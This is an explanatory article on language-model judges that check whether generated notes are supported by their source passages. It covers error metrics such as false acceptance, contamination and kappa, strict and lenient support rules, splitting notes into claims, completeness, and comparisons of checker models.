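# Can a language model check that a generated note is supported by its source document?

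## What a support filter does and how its errors are counted

A support filter checks whether notes written by a language model are supported by their source documents. Language models are the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a note is a short text that one writes from a document, such as a summary of a news story, a finding from a scientific paper or a prose version of a coded medical record. Notes sometimes contain statements that the document does not support, so many pipelines that generate notes use a language model as a judge. The judge compares each note with its source passage, which is the document or the part of it used to write the note, and gives the note a score. The filter keeps notes with a high enough score in the dataset and discards the rest.

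A note counts as supported only if its content is in the source passage or follows from it. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example from a CNN article, which describes Space Invaders as a classic video game "developed in Japan back in the late 1970's". If that sentence is the source passage, the note "Space Invaders comes from Japan and dates from the late 1970s" is supported. A summarisation model wrote that the game dates from 1970, which is unsupported. A note that the Japanese company Taito released the game in 1978 is also unsupported, even though it is true, because the passage neither states nor implies it. Kryściński and colleagues distinguish their task from fact-checking on the same ground, since a support checker may consult only the source, whereas a fact-checker may consult everything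 known. Many real notes are harder to classify than these.

A program cuts the document into passages, and a model writes a note from one of them. The judge then receives the passage and the note together and returns a score, which the program compares with a threshold. In CuratorKIT, an open-source Python library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), the judge lists which claims in the text (statements that a reader could check one at a time) have support and which do not, and gives a grounding score between 0 and 1. The default threshold is 0.7. A text that scores 0.42 goes into a file of rejects, with its score recorded as the reason. The user can choose a separate model as the judge or let the writing model score its own work, which is known as self-filtering.

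Some pipelines send a failed note back for repair. Fatehi, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR*, had GPT-4.1 write clinical notes from coded patient records. To be accepted, a note needed a factual accuracy score of at least 0.95, no serious unsupported claims, and passing results on tests of completeness and structure. The model had up to three rounds to meet these criteria. Of 1,485 patient encounters, 1,357 (91.4%) ended with an accepted note. This pass rate doesn't measure how many of the accepted notes are actually supported by their source records. Neither does the reported average factual accuracy of 0.980, because it comes from the same automatic evaluators that decided which notes passed. A physician informally reviewed a small subset.

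### Why a model does the checking

The first reason to use a model is that it costs less than an expert. Yehudai, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) put the price of a model call at $0.02 to $0.04 in *GENIE*, a method for generating question-answer pairs and summaries from documents, and the price of one expert-written question at about $4.45. At the expert's rate, their 300,000 examples would have cost over $1 million. Those prices are for writing, but a person checking a note also has to spend time reading the passage. Model checks still add to the cost of generating notes. Fatehi and colleagues spent about $0.096 and 77 seconds per encounter, and roughly $0.076 of that went to the evaluators, nearly four times as much as went to writing.

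A check is useful only if the judge catches the writer's mistakes, and people usually hope that checking is easier than writing. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) argue in *The Future of Facts* that it is easier because a check ends in a choice between two answers, while writing takes a long chain of word choices, and the difficulty compounds with each one. They also trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to tell a right answer from a wrong one before they could produce the right answer.

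*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much more accurate a model's answers become after the same model scores them and the low-scoring ones are removed, which is closer to what a filter does. On maths problems, medium-sized and large models generally gained accuracy and the smallest did not. On trivia questions, the gain stayed below one percentage point at every model size. Song and colleagues' explanation is that a model either learned the fact in training or did not, so checking the answer adds nothing. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested models on candidate answers supplied from outside, while Song and colleagues had models check their own, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

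Neither experiment applies directly to a support filter, because both concern facts that a model must recall from training, while a support judge is given the evidence. But the model that wrote the note was also given the evidence and still made mistakes. Whether checking a note against a passage is easier than writing it still has to be measured directly.

### From trained classifiers to prompted judges

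Researchers first treated automatic support checking as textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). The source was the premise and the note was the hypothesis. In 2019, Falke and colleagues found that existing entailment models did badly at this task without adaptation. Kryściński and colleagues therefore trained their own classifier, FactCC, on sentences from news articles that they had altered by rule, swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a "not". On 503 hand-labelled summary sentences, FactCC reached 74% accuracy with supported and unsupported sentences weighted equally. The same kind of network trained on a standard entailment dataset reached 52%, and guessing gets 50%. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez and colleagues found that entailment scores correlated with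 human ratings of faithfulness better than measures based on word overlap or question answering did, though only moderately (between 0.40 and 0.59).

Luo, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) then used a chatbot as the checker in *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization*. They gave ChatGPT the article and the summary, defined consistency as the article supporting all the information in the summary, and asked for a yes or a no. Without training for the task, ChatGPT matched or beat the specialised checkers on most of the test sets. It also tended to pass summaries that reused the article's wording, regardless of what they meant. Prompted judges have since become common, but trained classifiers did not disappear immediately. The faithfulness filter in Yehudai and colleagues' pipeline, for example, is an entailment model with 11 billion parameters.

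### Counting the errors

In this invented example, a pipeline has written 10,000 notes, and 2,000 of them are unsupported. The judge accepts 95% of the supported notes and 20% of the unsupported ones. Each note falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is supported and whether the judge accepts it.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
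| Unsupported | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

Most of the usual measures are one of these counts divided by another.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | unsupported notes ÷ all notes | 2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20% |
| False acceptance rate | unsupported notes kept ÷ all unsupported notes | 400 ÷ 2,000 = 20% |
| False rejection rate | supported notes discarded ÷ all supported notes | 400 ÷ 8,000 = 5% |
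| Contamination | unsupported notes kept ÷ all notes kept | 400 ÷ 8,000 = 5% |
| Accuracy | correct verdicts ÷ all notes | 9,200 ÷ 10,000 = 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the share of supported notes accepted and the share of unsupported notes rejected | (95% + 80%) ÷ 2 = 87.5% |

The base rate and the false acceptance rate are both 20% here by coincidence, and the two 5% figures also match by coincidence. The false acceptance rate and contamination are easy to confuse because they share a numerator, the 400 bad notes that the judge accepted. The false acceptance rate describes the judge, while contamination describes the final dataset and is the figure that affects whoever uses the notes.

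Cohen's kappa takes a little more work. It measures agreement between two raters after subtracting the agreement they would reach by chance, and here the two raters are the judge and the true labels. They agree on 92% of the notes. Now imagine a judge that accepts 80% of notes at random, when 80% of notes are in fact supported. It would be right to accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the notes and right to reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance alone yields 68% agreement. Kappa is the part of the remaining distance that the real judge covers:

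kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.75

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. The judge disagrees with the truth on 8% of notes, and a random judge would disagree on 32%. The judge therefore has a quarter of the disagreement expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.75.

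The judge in the example is 92% accurate but accepts one in five unsupported notes. Its accuracy is high because four in five notes are supported and it is good at accepting those. A judge that accepted every note without reading it would still be 80% accurate, with a kappa of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 50%. The pass rate can also be misleading. The judge in the example keeps 8,000 notes, the same as the number of supported notes, but 400 of those it keeps are unsupported.

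Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. If 2,000 of 10,000 notes are unsupported, a judge with 92% accuracy makes 800 mistakes. If all 800 are supported notes that it rejected, the finished dataset has no unsupported notes, but if all 800 are unsupported notes that it accepted, the false acceptance rate is 40% and about 9% of the notes in the dataset are unsupported.

Changing the threshold of a support filter lowers either false acceptances or false rejections and raises the other. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) shows this trade-off with a blood-test measure for prostate cancer in 2,162 men. With a low cut-off, the test flagged 99.6% of the men who had significant cancer but cleared only 3% of those who did not. With a higher cut-off, it flagged 72% of the first group and cleared 57% of the second. The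 same trade-off applies to a support judge that gives a graded score, so its false acceptance rate means little without the threshold and the false rejection rate at that threshold.

### The same judge on a different set of notes

Doctors know the next problem well. A test's own error rates stay roughly the same from one population to another, Monaghan and colleagues explain, but the chance that a positive result is right depends on how common the disease is. The counterpart for notes is contamination. Write b for the base rate, a for the false acceptance rate and r for the false rejection rate:

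contamination = b × a ÷ (b × a + (1 − b) × (1 − r))

Here is the judge from the example, with a at 20% and r at 5% throughout, on five different sets of 10,000 notes.

| Base rate | Notes kept | Unsupported notes among them | Contamination | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,425 | 20 | 0.2% | 94.9% | 0.22 |
| 5% | 9,125 | 100 | 1.1% | 94.3% | 0.55 |
| 20% | 8,000 | 400 | 5.0% | 92.0% | 0.75 |
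| 50% | 5,750 | 1,000 | 17.4% | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 2,750 | 1,800 | 65.5% | 81.5% | 0.42 |

The judge is the same in every row, but contamination ranges from 0.2% to nearly two thirds, and kappa rises and then falls. The top row has the highest accuracy and the lowest kappa, because when almost every note is supported, even a random judge agrees with the truth most of the time. Vanbelle and colleagues warn that kappa can be close to 0 even with 85% raw agreement when nearly all the cases are alike. So neither kappa nor contamination measured on one collection of notes transfers to another with a different base rate.

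Real base rates differ about as widely as the ones in the table. In the six test sets that Luo and colleagues used, the share of consistent summaries ran from 6.6% to 90.6%. With the example's error rates, contamination would be about 75% on the first of those mixes and 2% on the second. (The six sets began with different labelling schemes, so part of that spread may lie in the labels.)

The formula has a shorter form that is useful for reading published results. Filtering multiplies the ratio of bad notes to good ones by a ÷ (1 − r). In the example, the ratio starts at 2,000 to 8,000, or 0.25, and the multiplier is 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, which gives the 400 bad notes to 7,600 good ones. Yehudai and colleagues had people read samples of their generated answers, and the readers judged 53% faithful to the source before filtering and 76% after. The ratio of bad answers to good ones fell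 from 0.89 to 0.32, so their filters together passed unfaithful answers at a bit over a third of the rate for faithful ones. This estimate is rough because the samples held about 100 questions. It is still a better measure of the filters than the 76% alone, which also depends on how many answers were faithful before filtering.

All of this assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same when the base rate changes, which is doubtful for notes. A stronger writing model makes fewer mistakes, which lowers the base rate, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to detect. Song and colleagues tested maths problems rather than notes, and found that filtering helped less and less as they paired the same judge with more capable writers. Part of the decline is due to better writers leaving less to fix, but Song and colleagues also attribute it to errors that are harder to detect. Anyone who upgrades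 the writer but keeps the old judge should measure the false acceptance rate again.

Counting a support filter's errors requires a set of notes already known to be supported or unsupported. Human readers can label the notes, but they disagree with one another. Kryściński and colleagues tried crowdsourcing and gave up because the labels were too unreliable. They cite Falke and colleagues' finding that agreement reached a kappa of 0.75 only with twelve annotations per example. The CuratorKIT team (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) instead deliberately corrupted about 20% of their samples in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, for instance with answers that contradict the source, and counted how many the filter caught. Planted errors are easy to label, but they may be easier or harder to catch than the ones a model makes by itself.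 The untouched 80% can also contain unmarked natural errors, so the method cannot measure the base rate of errors. The team recommends testing a judge on labelled samples from its intended field before using it.

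## Deciding what counts as supported

Anyone who labels notes to test a filter needs a rule about what "supported" means. The same judge can have a low false acceptance rate under one rule and a high one under another. Notes that repeat or contradict the source passage get the same label under most rules. The label varies for notes that go a little further, for example by drawing a conclusion or adding something many readers already know.

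### Seven labels instead of two

In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give each sentence of a summary one of seven labels, instead of one of the usual two. They say a document implies a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the document is, and they don't count knowing what words mean as outside knowledge.

| Label | Meaning | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
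| Explicitly supported | The document implies the sentence and has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in it | The summary rewords a report that officials in Moscow opened a jet's "black box" on Friday |
| Implicitly supported | The document implies the sentence but has no equivalent for some part of it | The summary adds that this is "not the first time" a championship went to a city without bidding; the document describes an earlier case |
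| Contradicting | The document implies that the sentence is false | The summary calls a fight McGregor's eighth title defence; in the document it is his opponent's |
| Fabricated | The document does not contradict the sentence, but does not imply it even with outside knowledge | The summary has a golfer tying a record with two holes-in-one; the record was five by all players in one day |
| Out-dependent | The document implies the sentence only when combined with outside knowledge | The summary credits Jack Nicklaus with six Masters wins; the document mentions six green jackets |
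| Ambiguous | The sentence or the document has several readings that lead to different labels | The summary says a factory moved after "protests in 2007"; the year could date the protests or the move |
| No fact | The sentence has no factual content | "Would you like to learn more?" |

A two-label scheme handles sentences like the Nicklaus one badly. To judge it, a reader has to know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, so a golf fan would call the sentence supported and someone else might not.

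The dataset, VeriGray, has 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen3-8B and other models. About 61% of the sentences are explicitly supported and 13% implicitly supported. Another 15% are fabricated or contradict the source, 9% are out-dependent (they need outside knowledge to verify), and fewer than 1% are ambiguous. The share of unsupported sentences is therefore 15% if outside knowledge is allowed, 24% if it is not, and 37% if only explicit support counts.

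Whether to count out-dependent and ambiguous sentences as unsupported matters most for models that write well. Only 6% of GPT-5's sentences were fabricated or contradicted the source, but another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous, so its rate of unsupported sentences is either 6% or 22%.

Two graduate students labelled the sentences, searching the web when they could not decide from the document alone. They reviewed each other's work and rechecked any clear-cut label that at least one of five language models contradicted. Ding and colleagues report no agreement statistic, but other evidence suggests that two people working separately would often choose different labels. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 claims from 14 existing test sets and found 9.1% ambiguous and 6.7% mislabelled. Two annotators examined the 344 claims whose labels language models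 had most plausibly contradicted, and initially agreed on only 52.4% of them.

Ding and colleagues also tested how well models detect unfaithful sentences. They left out the out-dependent, ambiguous and no-fact sentences, which makes the test easier than real filtering. The false rejection rates below are calculated from their figures for balanced accuracy and the share of unfaithful sentences caught.

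| Judge | Balanced accuracy | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with retrieved web pages | 83.6% | 28% | 5% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 29% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 35% | 6% |
| QwQ 32B | 73.1% | 52% | 2% |
| MiniCheck 7B (trained for support checking) | 60.8% | 74% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 79% | 0.5% |

GPT-5's lead may be slightly overstated, since GPT-5 was one of the five models that helped check the labels. The web pages were also ones the annotators had already found useful.

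The prompted models mostly classed out-dependent sentences as supported. How much this raises the error rates depends on whether outside knowledge is allowed. For example, 1,000 sentences with VeriGray's mix would include 740 supported, 150 fabricated or contradicting, 90 out-dependent and 20 others to set aside. If GPT-5 accepted supported and unfaithful sentences at the rates in the table and passed all 90 out-dependent ones, it would keep about 830 sentences, of which 44 would be fabricated or contradicting. If outside knowledge is allowed, the false acceptance rate is 29% and contamination is 5%. If it is not, the 90 out-dependent sentences also count as mistakes, and the rates rise to 56% and 16%.

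A filter can also use the finer labels directly, by keeping only the sentences that the judge labels explicitly supported. With GPT-5 and the retrieved pages, this kept over 60% of the sentences, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful. However, the filter also discards most sentences that are sound inferences.

### A lenient rule and a strict one

Most filters define "supported" in the judge's prompt instead of using seven labels. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a lenient definition. The paper describes MSumBench, a collection of summaries of six kinds of text, from news to medical papers. One model defended each summary sentence, another attacked it and a third adjudicated, and human annotators were then shown the arguments. The adjudicator's guidelines allow a sentence to leave out details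 or to be more or less specific than the document. It may also draw "reasonable implications, logical conclusions, or appropriate generalizations", provided that the document's meaning explicitly supports them.

In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) use a much stricter prompt. A sentence passes only if the document directly supports or "trivially" entails every factual claim in it. When in doubt, the judge must "label the sentence as not faithful."

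Here is an invented source passage: "The Eiffel Tower in Paris, finished in March 1889, stood 300 metres high. Its permit ran for 20 years." Here is a note on it: "Workers finished the Eiffel Tower in March 1889. The city expected it to be temporary. It stands on the Champ de Mars and was 200 metres high at first."

| Claim in the note | Relation to the passage | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
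| Workers finished the tower in March 1889 | Stated | Accept | Accept |
| The city expected the tower to be temporary | Implied by the 20-year permit | Accept | Probably reject |
| The tower stands on the Champ de Mars | True, but absent | Reject | Reject |
| The tower was 200 metres high at first | Contradicted | Reject | Reject |

The two rules disagree only about the temporary tower. A 20-year permit makes the claim reasonable, but the inference is not trivial, since a city might issue such a permit and expect to renew it. Even the lenient rule excludes the Champ de Mars, because Min and colleagues count a fact as an error if the document cannot confirm it. However, their guidelines permit "more specific terms instead of the broader terms", so a judge could accept the Champ de Mars as a more specific term for Paris.

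"Reasonable" and "trivially" are inexact, so a rule works better when it includes decisions about common cases. For reported speech, Ding and colleagues let a summary state as fact what a named source says in the document, but not what an anonymous source says. Their judge's prompt also allows a sentence to be weaker or less certain than the document, but not stronger. Rounding needs a decision too, because Seo and colleagues found claims whose label depended on whether 1,000 may stand for 1,000.3. Worked examples in the prompt can convey these decisions. When Seo and colleagues added nine examples, eleven of twelve models scored higher, and they suspect that instructions alone cannot cover the edge cases.

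A judge may not follow the rule it is given. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models judged whether AI behaviour was safe, first under a strict rubric and then under a lenient one. Between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts changed, almost always in the expected direction, and ambiguous cases changed most. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studied health conversations, used a model to rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. This should have reversed every verdict, but only 16.8% reversed in the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% in those with LLaMA. Some of the rewritten criteria may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain such low figures. Neither experiment concerns support, so anyone who tightens a support rule should run the old and new versions on the same notes and check that the borderline verdicts change.

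Stricter checkers can also reject more good notes. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five judges check the same AI-written answers to scientific questions. The judges were different models, rather than one model under different rules. The most lenient marked about 3% of citations as unsupported, and the strictest marked as much as 18%. On 208 claims with human labels, the strictest judge rejected 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones, while the most lenient rejected 54% and accepted 90%. Much of the higher figure therefore came from rejecting supported claims, so a high rejection rate alone does not show that a filter is accurate.

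### Whole note, sentence or single claim

A judge can give one verdict on a whole note or a separate verdict on each sentence or claim. Smaller units make it harder to miss an error among correct statements. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) reports that its method performed better when the judge saw one sentence at a time instead of a paragraph. But a sentence usually contains several claims. Zhang and colleagues split about 10,000 summary sentences from two datasets and found roughly five claims per sentence.

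One of those sentences reported that a resolution passed with unanimous support, when the source said only that "the ayes have it". Another had sales-tax collection rising by 40%, when collection stood at 40% of some total, up from 32% a year earlier. Human raters had labelled both sentences faithful. (Raters often overlook one bad claim among good ones, which is the averaging in the title of Zhang and colleagues' paper.)

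To split a note, a model rewrites each sentence as a list of short statements that each make one claim and can stand alone. Zhang and colleagues used Gemma-3-27B for this step and withheld the source so that the model would list each sentence's claims without considering whether they were true. Five judges then checked each claim against the source separately. This method still produces false rejections. A manual check of 20 sentences that humans had rated faithful, but that all five judges agreed contained an unsupported claim, confirmed the error in only nine.

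Splitting a note can also remove context that the claims need. Without the note's first sentence, the judge can't identify "it" in "It stands on the Champ de Mars," and a strict rule would reject the claim as uncertain. Seo and colleagues found this problem in published test sets, in statements such as "This is not considered overpopulation." They used a model to check whether each statement could be verified when read alone, and discarded about 42% of their examples because the model labeled them ambiguous or unverifiable. Not all of these came from splitting, and the model may have been too strict, but missing context is clearly common.

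Splitting a sentence into separate facts can change its meaning in less visible ways. Min and colleagues' instructions for extracting facts include an example sentence about a resolution that authorises a winter shelter to operate from the start of December 2019 to the end of March 2020. One of the two facts in the example answer is that the shelter "will operate" between those dates, which turns a permission into a prediction. A filter that split notes this way could reject a correct note for a claim that isn't in the note. Splitting "sales fell because the factory closed" into "sales fell" and "the factory closed" also drops the causal claim, which may be the only unsupported part.

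If the judge sees the whole note along with the claim, it can tell what the claim's pronouns refer to. Ding and colleagues' prompt gives the judge the whole note with each sentence. Including the note does not fix a claim that the splitter has changed, so a sample of the split claims needs checking against the original notes. Splitting text into sentences can also fail when the text is not ordinary prose. In one group of question-answering and search outputs, Zhang and colleagues set aside 54% of the pieces as fragments or unclear.

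### When every claim must pass

Separate verdicts have to become one decision about the note. The strict method is to reject the note if any claim fails, which matches the meaning of "supported" but makes the judge's small errors add up. Let r be the false rejection rate for a single claim and n the number of claims. If the errors are independent, the share of fully supported notes that the filter loses is

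notes lost = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, it passes all ten claims of a good note with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The filter therefore discards about 18% of these notes.

| Supported claims wrongly rejected | 5-claim notes lost | 10-claim notes lost | 20-claim notes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

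GPT-5 wrongly rejected 6% of supported sentences in the VeriGray test, where summaries average about five sentences. If those errors were independent, requiring every sentence to pass would reject about 27% of fully supported summaries. The true loss may be smaller, because errors may cluster in the same summaries.

Unsupported notes benefit much less from the judge's mistakes. Suppose that the judge accepts 98% of supported claims and 20% of unsupported ones. A ten-claim note with one unsupported claim passes only if the judge accepts all ten claims, which happens 0.20 × 0.98⁹ = 17% of the time. A note with two unsupported claims passes about 3% of the time, so the unsupported notes that pass mostly contain a single unsupported claim.

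Having a second judge check every rejected claim would save many good notes. If the second judge has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the share of good ten-claim notes that are wrongly rejected falls from 18% to 0.4%. But an unsupported claim then has two chances to pass, so its chance of being accepted rises from 20% to 36%.

The other option is to tolerate some failures. A filter that requires 70% of claims to pass can keep a ten-claim note with three unsupported claims, which would mislead a user who reads "supported" strictly. Published figures differ in whether they count partial support as supported. *InsightRAG* (2026), a paper on AI-written scientific surveys, uses a judge that can call a claim fully supported, partially supported or unsupported. Its "Supported" rate combines the first two, so it includes claims that overstate their source. Several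 of the test sets that Zhang and colleagues describe count partial support as unsupported.

### Supported but incomplete

A note can be fully supported by its source and still mislead by leaving something out. For example, a trial report might say, "The drug halved headaches in 40 patients. Three of them developed liver damage." The note "The drug halved headaches in a trial of 40 patients" is fully supported, but a doctor who relied on it could harm someone. A support judge would not flag the missing liver damage because it checks only the claims in the note against the passage.

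Min and colleagues therefore score completeness separately. They list the key facts in each document, using categories suited to the type of text, and completeness is the share of those facts that the summary contains. On English documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 89% for faithfulness and 53% for completeness, and Gemma 2 27B scored 87% and 37%. A support filter would rate the two models almost equally, even though they differ considerably in how many key facts they keep. A low completeness score is not always a fault, since a summary has to leave things out. The annotators agreed more about whether a listed fact was present than about whether a sentence was faithful (0.79 against 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa).

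Requiring every claim to pass makes omission worse, because the filter favors shorter notes even when longer ones are just as accurate. If the filter wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, it rejects 33% of supported notes with twenty claims but only 10% of those with five.

Whether an omission makes a claim unsupported also depends on the rule. One MSumBench sentence gives drug concentrations as if they applied generally, while the source limits them to two laboratory systems. The human label was "faithful", and Min and colleagues' guidelines permit missing details and appropriate generalisations. Zhang and colleagues count the sentence as an error because dropping the condition changes the claim. Their reading is safer for a filter. Under it, a missing condition is a support failure if it makes the claim broader than the source, and only the omission of a separate fact, such as the liver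 damage, is a matter of completeness.

Detecting a missing fact automatically is hard because there is no sentence to check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change the source instead. If the source says that nearly three quarters of primary schools did well, they replace this with "two thirds" and measure how probable a language model finds the unchanged summary before and after:

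change = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens (words or pieces of words). The edit should make a summary that mentions "nearly three quarters" noticeably less probable. It should barely change the probability of a summary that says only "a large share", and that small change indicates an omission.

The test used 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair included a chosen fact, and the other left it out or made it vague. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that the method ranks a random summary with the omission as more suspicious than a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. With results averaged over up to three replacements per fact, the method scored between 0.764 and 0.825 across four models. The best method that compared only the texts scored 0.640. Asking Qwen2.5-14B eight times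 whether a summary omitted something, without telling it which fact to look for, scored 0.552.

Part of that success came from wording, because rephrasing the fact in the source without changing its meaning also made the summary less probable. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted this effect from the single-replacement scores, AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624, below the best text-only method. The test was also small, with only 80 pairs, 12 of which had construction defects. The method needs access to a model's token probabilities, and someone must first choose the facts to test. Before any judge can check for omissions, a pipeline therefore needs a list of what each note must contain, such as side effects in a trial report.

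## Building the filter: source passage, score, threshold and rejected notes

Anyone building a support filter makes five choices: what text the judge reads, what kind of model acts as judge, what scale it scores on, what score a note needs to pass, and what happens to notes that fail. CuratorKIT, the open-source library with the default threshold of 0.7, is a good worked example because Bhattacharjee and colleagues document how it handles each choice and tested several of them in their companion study of planted errors.

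### Which text the judge reads

The simplest option is to give the judge exactly the text that the writing model had. The pipeline then has to store each passage with its note, which CuratorKIT does by copying the passage into the note's record. If a pipeline has no record of which passage a note came from, it can search for one that resembles the note and show the judge that instead. But the search may return the wrong passage, and the judge may then reject a supported note. Some pipelines show the judge no source and filter on a quality score for things like helpfulness and clarity.

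Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared these options on 3,507 items from FaithDial, a set of conversational replies labeled for faithfulness to a source. The judges were Qwen models with 14, 27 and 35 billion parameters. In the table, recall is the share of faithful replies that the judge kept, precision is the share of kept replies that were faithful, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

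| What the judge saw | F1, 14B judge | F1, 27B judge | F1, 35B judge | Recall, 35B | Precision, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact passage | 0.494 | 0.594 | 0.614 | 64% | 59% |
| Retrieved passage | 0.514 | 0.573 | 0.590 | 62% | 57% |
| No source (quality score) | 0.291 | 0.185 | 0.184 | 14% | 27% |

A quality score can't replace a support check. With the 35B judge, it discarded 86% of the faithful replies, and most of the replies it kept were unfaithful. The difference between using exact and retrieved passages is much smaller, and the 14B judge did slightly better with retrieved text. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so differences of about 0.02 are weak evidence either way. A stronger reason to store the source passage is that doing so adds almost no overhead and removes one source of error.

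An F1 of 0.614 is still weak for a filter. The 35B judge discarded 36% of the faithful replies, and 41% of the replies it kept were unfaithful. That 41% is partly due to the test set, which consists mostly of unfaithful replies. In another run, a judge kept 98.1% of the faithful replies, but only 29.1% of the replies it kept were faithful, so at most 30% of the set can be faithful. The 35B judge therefore accepted at most 19% of the unfaithful replies. If only 20% of the replies were unfaithful and the error rates stayed the same, about 7% or less of the kept replies would be unfaithful.

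Passage length may also matter. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested commercial checkers on 29,320 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools eleven human-labelled datasets. One checker's balanced accuracy was 80.2% when the source had fewer than 200 words and 74.7% when it had 800 or more. The long sources came from a different mix of datasets, so length may not be the only cause. A judge that reads the whole document can also accept claims that match only parts the writing model never saw. These claims are unsupported if the rule requires support from the source passage.

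### What kind of model does the checking

Entailment classifiers are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and they return a probability for each sentence. But they can fail badly on unfamiliar material. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used one to score 1,800 AI-written summaries of clinical trials. One person rated 51 of the summaries, and the ratings for unsupported claims had essentially no correlation with the classifier's scores (−0.06). Williams attributes this to plausible claims scoring normally as long as they do not contradict the trial record. However, an entailment classifier is supposed to give such claims a low score. The problem may be this particular classifier, whose average entailment probability was only 0.16 to 0.25, depending on which model wrote the summaries.

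Two classifiers can also have the same pass rate but keep different notes. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), one classifier labeled 51.2% of 9,226 claims as supported and another labeled 52.1% as supported, but their labels matched on only 74.9% of the claims (kappa = 0.50).

Small trained checkers are language models with extra training on examples of supported and unsupported claims. MiniCheck 7B, which did poorly on the VeriGray sentences, was trained on about 35,000 examples, including 21,000 generated by a much larger model. Seo and colleagues first ranked it second among nine checkers. After they corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous claims, it fell to fifth, with an F1 of 81.2 (averaged over both classes) against 86.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It trailed the best prompted model most on claims that require combining several facts, and extra training on such claims helped.

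A small checker can also be less accurate on a new subject. In *FISCAL* (2025), MiniCheck 7B was 58.6% accurate on a set of financial claims, and training on financial examples raised this only to 62.6%.

With a prompted language model, the builder can put the support rule and worked examples in the prompt and revise both without retraining. Small prompted models make more mistakes than large ones. Zhang and colleagues compared their model judges with a person's labels on 492 summary sentences. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%.

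In 2026 several companies released decision models, another kind of checker. A decision model takes a claim and the evidence and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without writing text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes three answer formats: yes or no, a choice between named options, and a score on an ordered scale. Hobbs and Hinson report that decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in mid-November 2026, with balanced accuracies of 78.5% to 79.5%. Their own system, which combines three models and which their company sells, scored 79.5%.

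Decision models are very cheap. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared the decision model Jev 1.13.0 with GPT-6 Astra on the same 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. Jev cost about $0.05 per 1,000 claims and GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93, but their balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 73.3% and 73.8% respectively. The two models made different kinds of errors. Hobbs and Hinson found a similar pattern among unnamed commercial models on a sample of 2,992 claims.

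| Checker | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Contamination at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13.0 (decision model) | 23.2% | 18.2% | 6.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 14.1% | 26.6% | 4.6% |
| Hobbs and Hinson's Reader A (decision model) | 32.2% | 10.5% | 8.3% |
| Hobbs and Hinson's Reader C (general-purpose model) | 20.5% | 20.3% | 6.0% |

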